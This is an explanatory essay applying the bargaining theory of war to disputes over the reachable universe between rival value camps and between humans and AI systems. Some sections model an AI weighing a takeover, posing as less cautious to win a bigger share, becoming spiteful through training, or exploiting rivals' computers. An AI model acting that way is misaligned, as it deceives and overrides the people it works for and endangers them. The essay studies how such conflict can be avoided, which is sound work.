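# Why rational agents with rival values might fight over the long-term future of the universe

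## The puzzle: why fight when a deal would leave everyone better off?

Fighting destroys things, so two sides who can roughly foresee how a war would end could agree to a similar outcome now and keep what the war would have destroyed. Yet wars recur, and the bargaining theory of war, a body of work in political science and economics, tries to explain why rational parties still fight. Researchers developed the theory for states that quarrel over territory, but the same reasoning applies to the stars and galaxies that people, or their machines, might one day reach, and that different groups would like to use in very different ways.

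### The rivals and their aims

The parties could be states, political or religious movements, AI systems with their own aims, or whatever succeeds them over millions of years. They don't have to negotiate explicitly. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats humanity and AI as two bargaining parties without assuming they do, because an AI affects humans anyway, through what it produces and the resources it consumes.

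*Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) describes two camps with rival values. Cosmic preservationists see moral value in natural astronomical processes, including lifeless ones, and would leave distant galaxies as they are. Radical optimisers would rearrange those galaxies into whatever best serves some standard of value, for instance by turning planets into giant minds that experience well-being. No single galaxy can satisfy both camps. But the universe contains between 100 billion and a trillion galaxies, on the estimate the paper uses, and the camps could divide the ones within reach.

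Baum and Owe propose keeping Earth and its surroundings for existing life and letting the optimisers have the rest. Even if the whole Milky Way went to preservation, almost all of the accessible cosmos would remain for optimisation, so the optimisers would give up little to satisfy anyone whose main concern is life on Earth. The division offers very little to preservationists who care about every galaxy (a view Baum and Owe doubt), and they would hold out for a substantial share of the distant ones.

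Both camps can be rational and still fight. In *The Reasons for Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2009) count an action as rational if, given the agent's beliefs, it has the highest expected payoff of the actions available. The beliefs may be wrong, and the payoff need not be money or territory, or good for anyone else. They admit that a definition this loose can become a tautology, since any act can be called rational by saying that the agent must have liked it. The payoffs therefore need some natural description independent of the act. The definition also excludes some people, such as a leader who sees himself purely as the channel of a higher being, since he is not choosing between options and cannot be bargained with.

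Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives reasons to doubt that cleverer rivals would end up wanting the same things. Today someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfied preferences both want people to be healthy, because health serves both aims. With far more power to optimise, they would create increasingly different lives, and the pleasure-maximiser might end up with an undifferentiated bliss that contains hardly any preferences. People who start from different ethical premises can reflect for as long as they like, make no factual or conceptual mistakes, and still disagree widely. So intelligence alone does not remove the conflict of aims, though it might still prevent fighting.

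### The bargaining range

The standard model comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), which examines when two rational states could both prefer war to every available settlement. The whole prize is worth 1, so if side A gets a share x in a peaceful division, side B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A c_A and B c_B, both positive and measured as shares of the prize. We also assume, for now, that each side values a gamble at its average outcome.

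War is then worth this much to each side:

- A: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A
- B: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 − c_B = 1 − p − c_B

A will accept any share of at least p − c_A, since anything smaller is worse than fighting. B will accept a division if its own share, 1 − x, is at least 1 − p − c_B. Rearranged, that condition reads x ≤ p + c_B: B can live with any division that leaves A at most p + c_B. The bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to war, therefore runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. (At the two end points one side is merely indifferent.) Its width is

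(p + c_B) − (p − c_A) = c_A + c_B.

If A becomes more likely to win, the whole range shifts in A's favour, but its width stays the same unless it reaches the limit at 0 or 1. The losses from fighting create the gap between the two sides' minimum demands, so the gap exists as long as fighting causes any loss at all.

If A's probability of winning a war is p = 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. That adds up to 0.8, so war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Both sides would do better with any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. For example, a split of 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B would leave each side 0.1 better off than war.

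Because the costs c_A and c_B are measured relative to the prize, they reflect how much each side cares about winning as well as the damage a war would do. Two sides with little to gain from beating each other have high costs in this sense, even if a war would do little damage.

The range does not determine who gets the surplus. In a version of the model where A makes a demand and B must accept it or fight, A asks for 0.7 and B is just barely willing to accept. The two sides avoid war, though B gains nothing compared with fighting. A less lopsided division is x = p. *Causes of War* (2024), a survey of the field by the economists Baliga and Sjöström, points out that when both sides know the balance of power, each prefers a share in proportion to its strength over fighting, whatever its private costs of war.

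Fearon calls the underlying problem ex post inefficiency. Whenever a war has harmed both sides, both would have been better off reaching the same final result without fighting, even if the winner was glad to have fought. Historians often separate wars that leaders wanted from wars they stumbled into, and treat only the second kind as puzzling. By Fearon's argument, the wanted wars are just as puzzling, because the leaders knew in advance that fighting would do harm, and they might have gotten the same result with less of it. The argument doesn't apply to a party that enjoys fighting for its own sake.

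This result depends on three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that A would win. The sides may estimate it differently, but if they are rational they know that only one number can be right, and so they know that acceptable deals exist even if they can't tell which ones they are. Second, neither side is risk-seeking, which means roughly that each likes getting half of the prize for certain at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. Fearon considers this a safe assumption for heads of state, who mostly want to keep what they have, though he names Hitler as a possible exception. It is less obviously safe for agents that want whole galaxies. Third, the prize can be divided finely enough for some division to fall within the range that both sides prefer to fighting. Billions of separate galaxies seem likely to allow this, at least if the rivals care about quantity.

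The model also treats each side as a single decision-maker and war as one lottery that ends the contest. Baliga and Sjöström make the same simplifications and note that other researchers have relaxed each of them. Jackson and Morelli add two complications that would matter for large coalitions. Leaders may take the gains of a war while their followers bear the losses, and when there are many parties, every proposed agreement may have some group able to block it.

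### No world government, and a lot to gain

A common answer is that no authority stands above states to stop them from fighting. Kenneth Waltz made this argument in 1959, and it seems to apply even more strongly between star systems than between countries. Fearon agrees that the lack of an enforcer matters, but he thinks the usual argument is incomplete. Without an enforcer, parties can use force, but fighting is still destructive, and a party that can get the same result with less loss has every reason to do so. An explanation has to show how the lack of an enforcer keeps the parties from a deal they would both prefer. Fearon thinks this does happen in specific situations where one side would gain by breaking its word.

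The other common answer is that war breaks out when someone expects to profit from it. With p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1 as before, suppose that A currently holds only 0.2 of the prize. War is worth 0.5 to A, so A can expect to gain 0.3 by attacking. But B, which holds 0.8, would expect to end up with only 0.3 after a war, so it would do better to hand over 0.4 and keep the other 0.4 in peace. A's large expected gain explains why the present division cannot last, but to explain why it would change through war, we also need to know what keeps B from conceding or A from accepting.

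If both sides agree on the odds, they cannot both prefer war to the same division. In the example, A would fight only if its share fell below 0.5, and B only if A's share went above 0.7. If they disagree about the odds, there may be no division that both prefer to war. Fearon imagines two players who can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. With even chances, fighting is worth $30 to each, and many splits would give both more than that. If each is certain of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much. But two rational players who disagree this way ought to suspect that one of them is missing something, and both would gain by sharing what they know, so their disagreement needs explaining. More generally, Jackson and Morelli argue that war requires at least one side to expect the gains from war to exceed its costs, and that something must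 also have gone wrong in the bargaining.

### Gains from compromise between different values

In Fearon's model, the sides want exactly opposite things. If they are neutral towards risk, as in the sums above, their only reason to settle is to avoid the waste of fighting. If both dislike risk, they also prefer a guaranteed share to the gamble of war, even if war wastes nothing. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gives another reason to settle, which can hold even when fighting wastes nothing and neither side dislikes risk. He imagines two ideologies racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The winner gets the future light cone, meaning every region that anything setting out from Earth could ever reach. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them. The animal welfarists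 want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that means losing most habitats. Each side has a 50% chance of winning. Victory is worth 100 to a side and defeat 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

Now suppose the welfarists offer to remove about 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that the large animals do not depend on. They would keep some of every kind for diversity and fill gaps with robot animals and suffering-free simulations. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might value this at about 60, where total victory is 100, and he puts its value to the welfarists at 60 too. Both sides would therefore do better with a guaranteed 60 from the deal than with an expected 50 from fighting.

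The figure of 60 is made up, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. When two sets of values are not perfect opposites, each side can start by giving up what it values least and the other values most, so the possible deals lie on a curve that bulges out beyond the straight line of gambles. As an illustration, Tomasik sets the ecologists' value at 100 minus one hundredth of the square of the welfarists' value. An even deal on that curve gives each side about 62. For odds of 80 to 20 in the ecologists' favor, he uses the mathematician John Nash's rule, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over fighting. This gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34, compared with the 80 and 20 they could expect from the race.

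Tomasik concedes in a note that the gain from a deal can vanish. Suppose one agent wants only paperclips and another only staples, both are neutral towards risk, and the first is twice as powerful. They value a guaranteed split of two thirds to one third as much as a lottery for everything at those odds, so a deal benefits them only by avoiding the losses from fighting. Small differences in taste restore the gain. A paperclip-maker needs planets with iron and carbon, while someone who wants to run vast numbers of happy minds needs stars for energy, so they can trade. The preservationists and optimisers probably fall somewhere between these cases. They have room to trade if the preservationists treasure some galaxies more than others and the optimisers count only usable matter and energy, but much less if both count galaxies one by one.

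All of this assumes that someone can enforce a compromise. Tomasik acknowledges that this is hard when one faction might control everything and face no opposition. He thinks the easiest time to divide the light cone is before the first self-copying probes leave.

### Wars, races and standing arms

Costly conflict is any fight or race that leaves every party worse off, by its own values, than some available agreement would. Open war is the obvious form, but the damage may go beyond what weapons destroy. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* raises the possibility that groups threaten to bring about what their rivals most abhor, and that some carry out these threats, which could make the future worse than nothing.

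A race can waste part of the prize even without violence. Suppose A and B each spend 0.05 of the prize to move faster, and their efforts cancel out. The odds are still 0.6 to 0.4, but a tenth of the prize is gone. Tomasik quotes an example from the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggested in 2008 that charities for and against gun control should redirect equal amounts of their spending to a cause they both support. Tomasik had never heard of an organisation that arranges this.

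The least visible form is an armed peace. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that repeatedly decide how much to arm and whether to attack, where arms also bring leverage over disputed issues. Fearon explains that a state that arms to deter its rival makes peace less valuable to itself, so the rival must arm more to deter it. This feedback, not uncertainty about the other's intentions, causes the waste. In the running example, if the sides settle at 0.6 but each must spend 0.05 on arms over the life of the settlement, they end with 0.55 and 0.35, which still beats the 0.5 and 0.3 they would get from war. If each must spend more than 0.1, both do better with a war that would end the need for arms, even though a disarmed peace would be better still. Garfinkel and Syropoulos describe earlier models in which arming for leverage can prevent war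 in the short run, but peace later breaks down if a victory would bring an advantage in every future conflict or remove the rival for good.

### Where the bargaining can fail

Fearon takes hidden information and unenforceable promises seriously as explanations for fighting. He considers a third explanation, indivisible stakes, logically sound but less convincing. Each of the three can take several forms in a conflict over the resources of space.

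One side may have private information about its strength, its aims or how much it would lose by fighting. Because that side would gain by exaggerating, the other has reason to disbelieve it even when it is honest. A commitment problem arises when power is shifting, because the side that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep sharing, and the declining side may prefer a preventive war now. Advanced AI could make such a shift very fast and give one party a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. Where striking first greatly improves the odds, both sides may attack pre-emptively although both would rather have peace. If early settlers keep what they reach, every group has a motive to set out before anyone has agreed on shares. Some stakes may lose most of their worth when shared, so that no division is better for both sides than fighting.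 In a commitment race, each party hurries to bind itself to a demand before the other does, and both can end up bound to incompatible demands.

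## How the size of the prize changes the room for agreement

The bargaining range, as a share of the prize, equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting divided by the prize's value. The same war therefore leaves less room for agreement when the prize is larger. If each side would lose assets worth K in a fight over something worth V, the range covers 2K/V of the prize, so doubling V halves that share.

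V could be enormous in space. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. More distant galaxies recede too fast for anything from Earth to reach them. Suppose that two rivals value resources linearly, so that twice as many stars are worth twice as much to them, and that each would lose one planetary system, with all its cities, in a war. Each would then lose 5 × 10⁻²² of the prize, and the bargaining range would be two stars wide.

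Two sides who agreed exactly on the odds could still settle inside that range, but the slightest disagreement can close it. As Fearon points out, the range shrinks when both sides are optimistic. If A puts its own chance of winning at p_A and B puts A's chance at p_B, A demands at least p_A − c_A and B concedes at most p_B + c_B, so the width falls to

c_A + c_B − (p_A − p_B).

If each side would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting, some division is acceptable to both as long as their estimates of one side's chance of winning differ by less than 0.2. But when the prize is 2 × 10²¹ stars and war would destroy only two stars, a difference of one in a billion amounts to two trillion stars, enough to rule out agreement between linear agents. The resources needed to keep an agreement can also rule it out. If inspectors and guards used up a billionth of the prize, linear agents would lose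 less by fighting. A fixed expense, such as paying the negotiators, is less of a worry because it doesn't grow with the prize.

### Wars that endanger the prize itself

Some of the losses from war do grow with the prize. Suppose a war carries a 5% risk of destroying both sides or making the whole prize useless to them. With p = 0.6 and no other losses, war is worth 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 to A and 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 to B. B would concede up to 0.62, so both sides would do better with any deal that gives A a share between 0.57 and 0.62. This range is 5% of the prize, the same as the risk, however large the prize is. If the prize is every reachable star, the range contains 10²⁰ stars.

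This probably helps most while the rivals still share one planet. A war that might kill everyone on Earth also threatens the chance to settle other stars, at least for anyone who needs survivors to do it. Once each side has settlements around many stars, a war is less likely to destroy both. An AI that expected to survive a war on Earth would also see less risk.

War could also delay both sides' settlement of the universe. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) puts the limit of travel at 16.6 billion light years for a craft leaving today at the speed of light. (Toby Ord calls the region inside that limit the affectable universe.) Because space is expanding, the limit shrinks by about one light year for every year of delay. A war that stopped all settlement for a century would put roughly one part in 50 million of the prize out of reach, or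 some 36 trillion stars. That loss is far greater than the ruin of any planet, but if each side were too optimistic about winning and their estimates of the odds differed by one in ten million, the difference would outweigh the loss and no division would suit both.

A shared danger widens the range of acceptable divisions, but the sides still need a way to propose one. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models a crisis in which they can't. Two sides let the crisis escalate until one gives way or a disaster overtakes both. The side that gives way gets 1, its rival gets 1 plus whatever winning is worth to it, and a disaster leaves both with 0. If winning is worth 0.5 to each side, the crisis ends peacefully 80% of the time, but if winning is worth 5, it does so only 29% of the time. Higher stakes can also leave both sides worse off. In one example, the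 average value of winning rises from 1/2 to 2/3, yet each side's expected payoff falls from about 1.15 to 1.12 because both hold out longer and meet disaster more often.

### Attitudes to risk

An agent may not value resources linearly, and might care far more about its first star system than its millionth. Florida State University's *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a lecture on Fearon's model, allows for this by giving a share x the value x^ρ. An agent is risk-averse if ρ is below 1, meaning it prefers a sure share to a gamble with the same average, and risk-seeking if ρ is above 1. The table compares three exponents when the odds are even and each side loses 0.1 in value from fighting.

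| Value of a share x | Sure half | Coin toss for everything | War | Shares for A that both sides accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root (ρ = 1/2) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 to 0.84 |
| Linear (ρ = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Squared (ρ = 2) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | none |

War is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each side in every row. If an agent's value is the square root of its share, a share of 0.4² = 0.16 is worth 0.4 to it, so A accepts any share above 0.16, and B accepts any split that leaves A below 0.84. If an agent's value is the square of its share, it needs a share of √0.4, about 0.63, and the two sides can't both have that much.

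The gap between the first two rows grows as the costs of war shrink relative to the prize. With no costs, the linear range is the single point 0.5, while the square-root range still runs from 0.25 to 0.75. So a risk-averse agent has good reason to divide billions of galaxies by agreement, even if war would barely damage them.

Mild risk-seeking does not always rule out a division. At the odds and costs in the table, both sides prefer some division to war up to an exponent of about 1.32. In Florida State University's example, where one nation wins 40% of the time and war costs each side 0.2, both sides would still accept a range of divisions at an exponent of 1.5, but none at 2.

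Even agents with squared value have a better option than war. A lottery that gives each side an even chance of the whole prize is worth 0.5 to both, while a war with the same odds is worth 0.4. Both would prefer any lottery that gives A a chance between 0.4 and 0.6 to war, so they again have a range of possible agreements, with chances in place of shares. This requires the loser to honour the result. Fearon compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler who accepts a series of bets that he can expect to end in ruin. An agent that stakes everything on a coin toss ten times in a row has about one chance in a thousand of surviving, so few such agents may last long enough to compete for galaxies.

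Carl Shulman, in a conference abstract on AI systems that could seize resources, argues that many utility functions lead to risk aversion over resources, apart from a narrow class of exceptions. A risk-averse AI would tend to accept a credible offer of cooperation unless it was very likely to win a fight. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers a risk-neutral AI with an even chance of taking over, which would demand more than half the universe. Such an offer would give up a lot, the AI might use its share to seize the rest, and it might not believe the offer. If an AI with the same odds valued resources by their square root, it would accept anything above a quarter, ignoring the costs of fighting.

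In its essay on convergence and compromise, Forethought gives a reason to doubt that very rich agents would be easy to satisfy. Self-interested wants are usually satisfied quickly, so people who become millions or billions of times richer would spend most of the extra wealth on whichever wants take the most to satisfy. These may be altruistic, but someone could equally want to keep adding blissful copies of himself, or to collect galaxies. An agent with both kinds of want could be risk-averse when bargaining over one star system but value resources almost linearly when bargaining over billions of galaxies. Shulman's argument then seems most plausible for an AI that owns little and could lose everything, and weaker for one that is already secure. Timing also matters, because a deal made now might give many people most of what they want using fairly few resources, and Forethought notes that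 the same people would be much harder to satisfy once they were rich.

### Conflict that costs the agents little or nothing

All of this assumes that the agents would rather avoid the damage of war. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, which introduces a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, questions that assumption. A war between AGIs that destroys things people value would probably be bad for the AGIs too, but it doesn't have to be. If no available outcome is better than the war for all the fighters, then the war isn't inefficient by their own values.

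In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton gives two examples. A purely spiteful agent acts as though it wanted to minimise its rival's success. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. Two unforgiving agents who prefer different settlements behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to make one. Clifton thinks conflict with literally no downside for the agents is quite unlikely, but he treats these cases as extremes on a spectrum, and weaker versions still shrink the range of settlements both sides would accept.

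In the running example, with p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1, suppose each side subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own. Damage to the rival then partly offsets a side's own losses, and the range of acceptable splits narrows from 0.5–0.7 to about 0.57–0.63. If each side minded its rival's gains as much as it liked its own, the costs would cancel and the range would close.

Enjoyment of fighting is a little different, because the other side can sometimes concede enough to prevent a fight. If A gets 0.15 from the fighting itself, which more than offsets its losses from fighting, it demands a share of at least 0.65. B would still concede up to 0.7, so a deal is possible even though A gains from fighting. A deal becomes impossible only if A's enjoyment exceeds both sides' combined losses from fighting, which are 0.2 here.

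An AI could become spiteful without anyone intending it. Clifton points out that if training selects the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent has reason to accept a lower score so long as its opponents lose more. Evolutionary game theorists have studied similar pressures towards spite. An AI that infers its values from human behaviour might also pick up biases towards conflict that those people would not endorse. Competition for status can have much the same effect as spite. Forethought mentions agents who want more galaxy-sized art installations than their rivals have, and for them destroying a rival's installation would be about as good as building another.

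Two AIs could also do terrible harm to people without being spiteful. If they had linear values and ruined Earth while fighting over the reachable stars, each might lose less than one part in 10²¹ of what it was fighting for. Some deal would still be better for both, but they would gain almost nothing by finding it. This seems a more likely danger than pure spite, because it requires only that the AIs care about something other than Earth.

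### Would a mature future be zero-sum?

Another pessimistic argument concerns a distant future in which science is complete and every agent uses its territory as well as physics allows. Agents might still gain from trade because some are better at certain tasks, or because one huge computer is more efficient than several smaller ones. But eventually they would have made all such trades, and from then on one agent could gain only what another lost.

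Moving a border between two agents' shares leaves the total unchanged, but fighting over the border reduces it, because war uses up some of the resources. A peaceful division still saves c_A + c_B, the two sides' combined losses from war, so even agents with nothing left to trade share an interest in avoiding war. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this a mixed-motive setting, where interests are partly shared and partly opposed.

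Agents with no new trades left to make may still depend on existing ones. If two of them share a computer, or each supplies what it makes best, a war would end the arrangement. Suppose that cooperation makes every share worth 10% more in peace than after a war. In the running example, A would then accept as little as about 0.45 and B would concede up to about 0.73, a range 0.27 wide. With nothing to gain from cooperation, the range would shrink to 0.2, which still leaves room for agreement.

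It is also unclear whether trade would run out. Forethought expects less trade based on different forecasts, since investors with superintelligent advisers would disagree less often. But agents could still have other reasons to trade. They might want different kinds of star system, as in Tomasik's examples, or care more about nearby places. They might also differ in patience or in their attitudes to risks that nobody can remove, such as the chance that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Some could even pursue their different aims with the same resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might build a single society whose members have plenty of both.

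Gains like these are least likely between agents with linear values and very specific aims, such as Tomasik's makers of paperclips and staples. Forethought gives the example of two people who both care about worship but follow different gods. Each would probably gain more from trading with an environmentalist than with the other worshipper, because no act of worship can serve both gods.

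## Private information: bluffing about strength, costs and aims

Even when many divisions would suit both sides, neither may know exactly how little the other would accept. B knows how much a war would hurt it and how badly it wants the prize, while A has to guess. If A offers too little, hoping to concede less, B may fight.

### A safe offer or a gamble

Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6 at a cost of 0.1, and both sides know this. B's cost is either 0.05 or 0.3, and only B knows which. War is then worth 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 to a low-cost B and 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 to a high-cost B. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or fights. (If B is indifferent, it accepts.)

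If A offers 0.35, B accepts whatever its cost, and A keeps 0.65. If A offers 0.1, a high-cost B accepts and A keeps 0.9, but a low-cost B fights, which leaves A with 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. An offer between the two, such as 0.2, gives a high-cost B more than it needs to accept, and a low-cost B still fights.

Let h be the chance that B's cost is high. On average the low offer gives A

0.9h + 0.5(1 − h) = 0.5 + 0.4h,

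which is more than 0.65 whenever h is above 0.375. At h = 0.6 the low offer is worth 0.74 to A, so A makes it, and war follows 40% of the time. Each of those wars destroys 0.15 of the prize. A accepts the risk because it saves 0.25 whenever B turns out to have a high cost.

The political scientist Branislav Slantchev, in a 2005 lecture, calls this the risk-return trade-off and distinguishes it from miscalculation. In his example, A and B dispute land worth $10 billion, and A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is too weak to fight for any of it. A does best to demand all the land and accept a 30% risk of war. If war follows, A has not miscalculated, because it knew the risk when it made the demand.

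Writing c_L and c_H for B's two possible costs, A gambles when

h > (c_A + c_L) / (c_A + c_H).

The threshold doesn't depend on A's chance of winning, so two sides who agree exactly about the odds can still go to war. It also stays the same if all three costs shrink in proportion. If the prize became a thousand times larger and the damage from war didn't change, each cost would be a thousandth of its former share of the prize, but A would still gamble at any h above 0.375. Agents with linear values would therefore be as willing to take this gamble over galaxies as over a province.

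B may also hide its aims or its attitude to risk. Hiding its aims matters because a B that cares little about winning is in the same position as one with high costs of fighting. To see why attitude to risk matters, consider Forethought's AI with an even chance of taking over. Ignoring its own losses from fighting, it would hold out for half the prize if it valued resources linearly, but would accept a quarter if it valued them by their square root, which makes it more cautious. If people have linear values and would lose 0.1 by fighting, where the whole prize is worth 1, they should offer a quarter rather than half once they think it more than about 29% likely that the AI is the cautious kind. If people also value resources by their square root, they need to be about 66% sure. The cautious AI has an incentive to pose as a linear one to get the larger offer.

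### Why talk fails, and what a costly signal does

Suppose B announces that its cost is low. If A believed this, it would offer 0.35 and there would be no war. But a high-cost B would make the same announcement, since telling the truth would get it only 0.1. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement even when B is honest.

B needs to do something that a high-cost B would not find worth copying. But when A makes the only offer, a low-cost B has no reason to give anything up to send such a signal, because it can get at most 0.35, which is what it would get from war. To have a reason, it needs some share of the gains from peace. Suppose the sides split those gains evenly once A has formed a view of B's cost. B then gets 0.425 if A takes it for low-cost and 0.3 if A takes it for high-cost.

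A high-cost B would give up as much as 0.125 to pass for a low-cost one. A low-cost B that sent no signal would reject 0.3 and fight, which is worth 0.35 to it, so it would give up at most 0.075 to convince A. A useful signal must therefore reduce a high-cost B's payoff by more than 0.125 and a low-cost B's by less than 0.075. Publicly destroying a fixed amount of resources would not work here, because both types would lose the same amount.

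Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, points out that badly trained troops perform miserably in military exercises, so a weak army can't easily use them to look strong. An open debate over the military budget can likewise reveal whether a government has the support it claims.

### Disagreement about strength, and what fighting teaches

The sides may also disagree about who would win. In Slantchev's model of this, A is either strong, and wins with probability p_H, or weak, and wins with probability p_L. A believes with probability q_A that it is strong, and B believes with probability q_B that A is strong. No division suits both sides if

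(q_A − q_B)(p_H − p_L) > c_A + c_B.

Slantchev calls this condition mutual optimism. The gap between the two sides' estimates depends on how far they disagree about a fact and how much that fact affects who wins. Suppose A has a weapon untested in war, and A's chance of winning is 0.8 if it works and 0.4 if it doesn't. A is 80% sure that it works, so it puts its chance of winning at 0.72. B thinks the weapon is only 20% likely to work, so it puts A's chance at 0.48. The gap of 0.24 exceeds their combined costs of 0.2, and they fight. If a working weapon would raise A's chance only to 0.6, the same disagreement would produce a gap of just 0.12, and they could settle. The risk of war from an untested technology is therefore greatest when the technology might be decisive.

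Fighting can settle such a disagreement, because the results depend on the two sides' actual strength. In 1866 most observers thought Prussia was weaker than Austria. Prussia then routed the Austrian army at Königgrätz, Austria sought peace, and the war ended in less than a month and a half.

Fighting a war also shows who can bear the losses, but this takes longer. If A raised its offer as soon as B refused the first one, a weak B, which loses more in each battle, would refuse too. In an example from Slantchev's lecture, B gets land worth $2.5 billion if it convinces A that it is strong, and nothing if A knows that it is weak. Each battle costs a weak B $0.5 billion and a strong B $0.1 billion. Five battles would cost a weak B everything it could gain by pretending, so a B that fights all five is probably strong, and A can safely improve its offer. (This calculation assumes that the rest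 of the war looks the same after each battle as before it, which Slantchev admits is a drastic simplification.) By his count, only about 36% of wars since 1815 ended in a clear military victory, and the others ended in settlements while both sides could still fight.

### AI systems and distant rivals

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that a war between people and AI systems of roughly human-level power would be unusually hard to predict. An AI's test scores do not translate into odds of victory. Nobody has fought such a war, and the outcome might depend more on control of computer networks than on territory. Biological and chemical weapons might not harm an AI. An AI might also use strategies it never showed in testing, and make decisions far faster than any human commander.

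Goldstein recognises that shared uncertainty doesn't prevent a deal, so he gives further reasons to expect disagreement. AIs and people may weigh the same evidence differently. Many people might assume that an AI could never be more than a docile tool, and so treat their own victory as certain. Bluffing may also work better when nobody has a good estimate to check it against. People's confidence that AIs can't act for themselves will probably fade as AIs do more on their own, but a difference in how the two sides reason could last much longer.

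Unfamiliar values make the screening problem worse. States know roughly what other governments want, and they judge each other's aims partly from long records of past disputes. People would have no such record for a new AI. They might not be able to tell whether it wanted a few star systems or as many galaxies as it could get, and those two AIs would accept very different offers.

Rivals around different stars would also see each other with a delay. From 1,000 light years away, a party sees its rival as it was 1,000 years ago. If the rival's industry doubles every century, it has grown about a thousandfold since then, and some of that growth may be hidden from telescopes anyway. This delay matters less if both sides have stopped growing and know all the relevant physics, since each could then calculate what the other's star systems can support.

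Distance would also slow how quickly the two sides learn from fighting. The median war in Slantchev's data lasted under six months, which he takes as a sign that the two sides learn quickly. If two governments 100 light years apart exchanged one offer and one reply after each of five battles, the messages alone would take 1,000 years. Commanders at the front could make peace sooner if their governments let them, and an AI could send a copy of itself with full authority to settle. But they would still know the situation at home only as it was when the latest message they received was sent.

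### When proof removes the problem

The difficulty might disappear if B could prove its costs, for instance by letting in inspectors. Under certain conditions, parties who can prove what they know will act as if they had revealed all of it, a result economists call unravelling. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, trace the classic argument for this to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, economists who both published on it in 1981.

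Suppose that B's cost is 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, all equally likely, and that the sides again split the gains from peace evenly. If B proves that its cost is c, it gets 0.45 − c/2, which is 0.425, 0.4, 0.35 or 0.3. If B stayed silent whatever its cost, A would go by the average cost and offer about 0.37. B would then do better by proving its cost if that cost is 0.05 or 0.1. A can therefore infer from silence that B's cost is 0.2 or 0.3, and it offers a silent B only 0.325. B then prefers to prove its cost if it is 0.2 as well. B gains nothing from proof only if its cost is 0.3, and A can now infer that cost from B's silence.

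This works only if A knows that B can prove its cost. Otherwise, B might be silent only because it has no proof. Proving the cost must also take few resources, or B won't do so when it has little to gain. And B must be unable to fake the proof.

B also has less reason to be open if A will use what it learns to offer B only the least it would accept. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations where the informed side prefers to reveal only part of what it knows. Partial disclosure can sometimes prevent a war. In the earlier case with two possible costs, suppose there are 100 Bs, 40 with a low cost and 60 with a high one. An inspector identifies 36 of the high-cost Bs and reports only that each of the other 64 might have a low cost. Of those 64, 24 have a high cost, which is exactly 37.5%, so A gains nothing by gambling and can offer each of the 64 Bs 0.35. The 36 identified Bs accept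 0.1, and nobody fights. A still averages 0.74, while the other 24 high-cost Bs get 0.35 instead of 0.1.

An arrangement like this seems to require B to commit to a reporting rule before it knows what the inspector will find. *From Design to Disclosure* shows that, under standard assumptions, voluntary disclosure leads to virtually the same set of possible payoffs as this kind of commitment. But some of those outcomes leave the informed side worse off than if it had no evidence to show.

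Proving one's strength can also expose a weakness. In an example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, B has a weak point in one of two places. A would lose more by striking the wrong place than it would gain by striking the right one, so it strikes neither as long as it has no idea which is weak. Inspectors who came to measure B's strength would also find the weak point, so a strong B turns them away. If A thinks B is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and the strong B fights.

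China faced a similar choice in 1950, when the United States was deciding whether to invade North Korea. By Slantchev's account, the Americans would have stayed out if they had seen the Chinese army preparing to intervene. But American aircraft could then have bombed the army, and China had no air force to protect it. So China moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea in secret, and the Americans took the lack of visible preparations as a sign that China would not fight. An AI that could break into its rivals' computers would face a similar problem, since demonstrating this ability would show them which vulnerabilities to fix.

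### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a way for a party to reveal private information without letting its rival exploit it. Each party delegates its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that takes account of the other parties' devices before it acts. The device reveals its owner's private information only to parties whose devices will reveal theirs and carry out an agreed plan. If one party submits a different device, the others withhold their information from it and punish it. B can then reveal its weak point to A, because A has already committed not to attack it.

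Their theorem identifies all the payoffs that such devices can support in equilibrium, where no party could gain by switching to a different device while the others kept theirs. The payoffs must meet two conditions:

- Some joint plan produces them. The plan may depend on everyone's private information and on a random draw that all parties can see.
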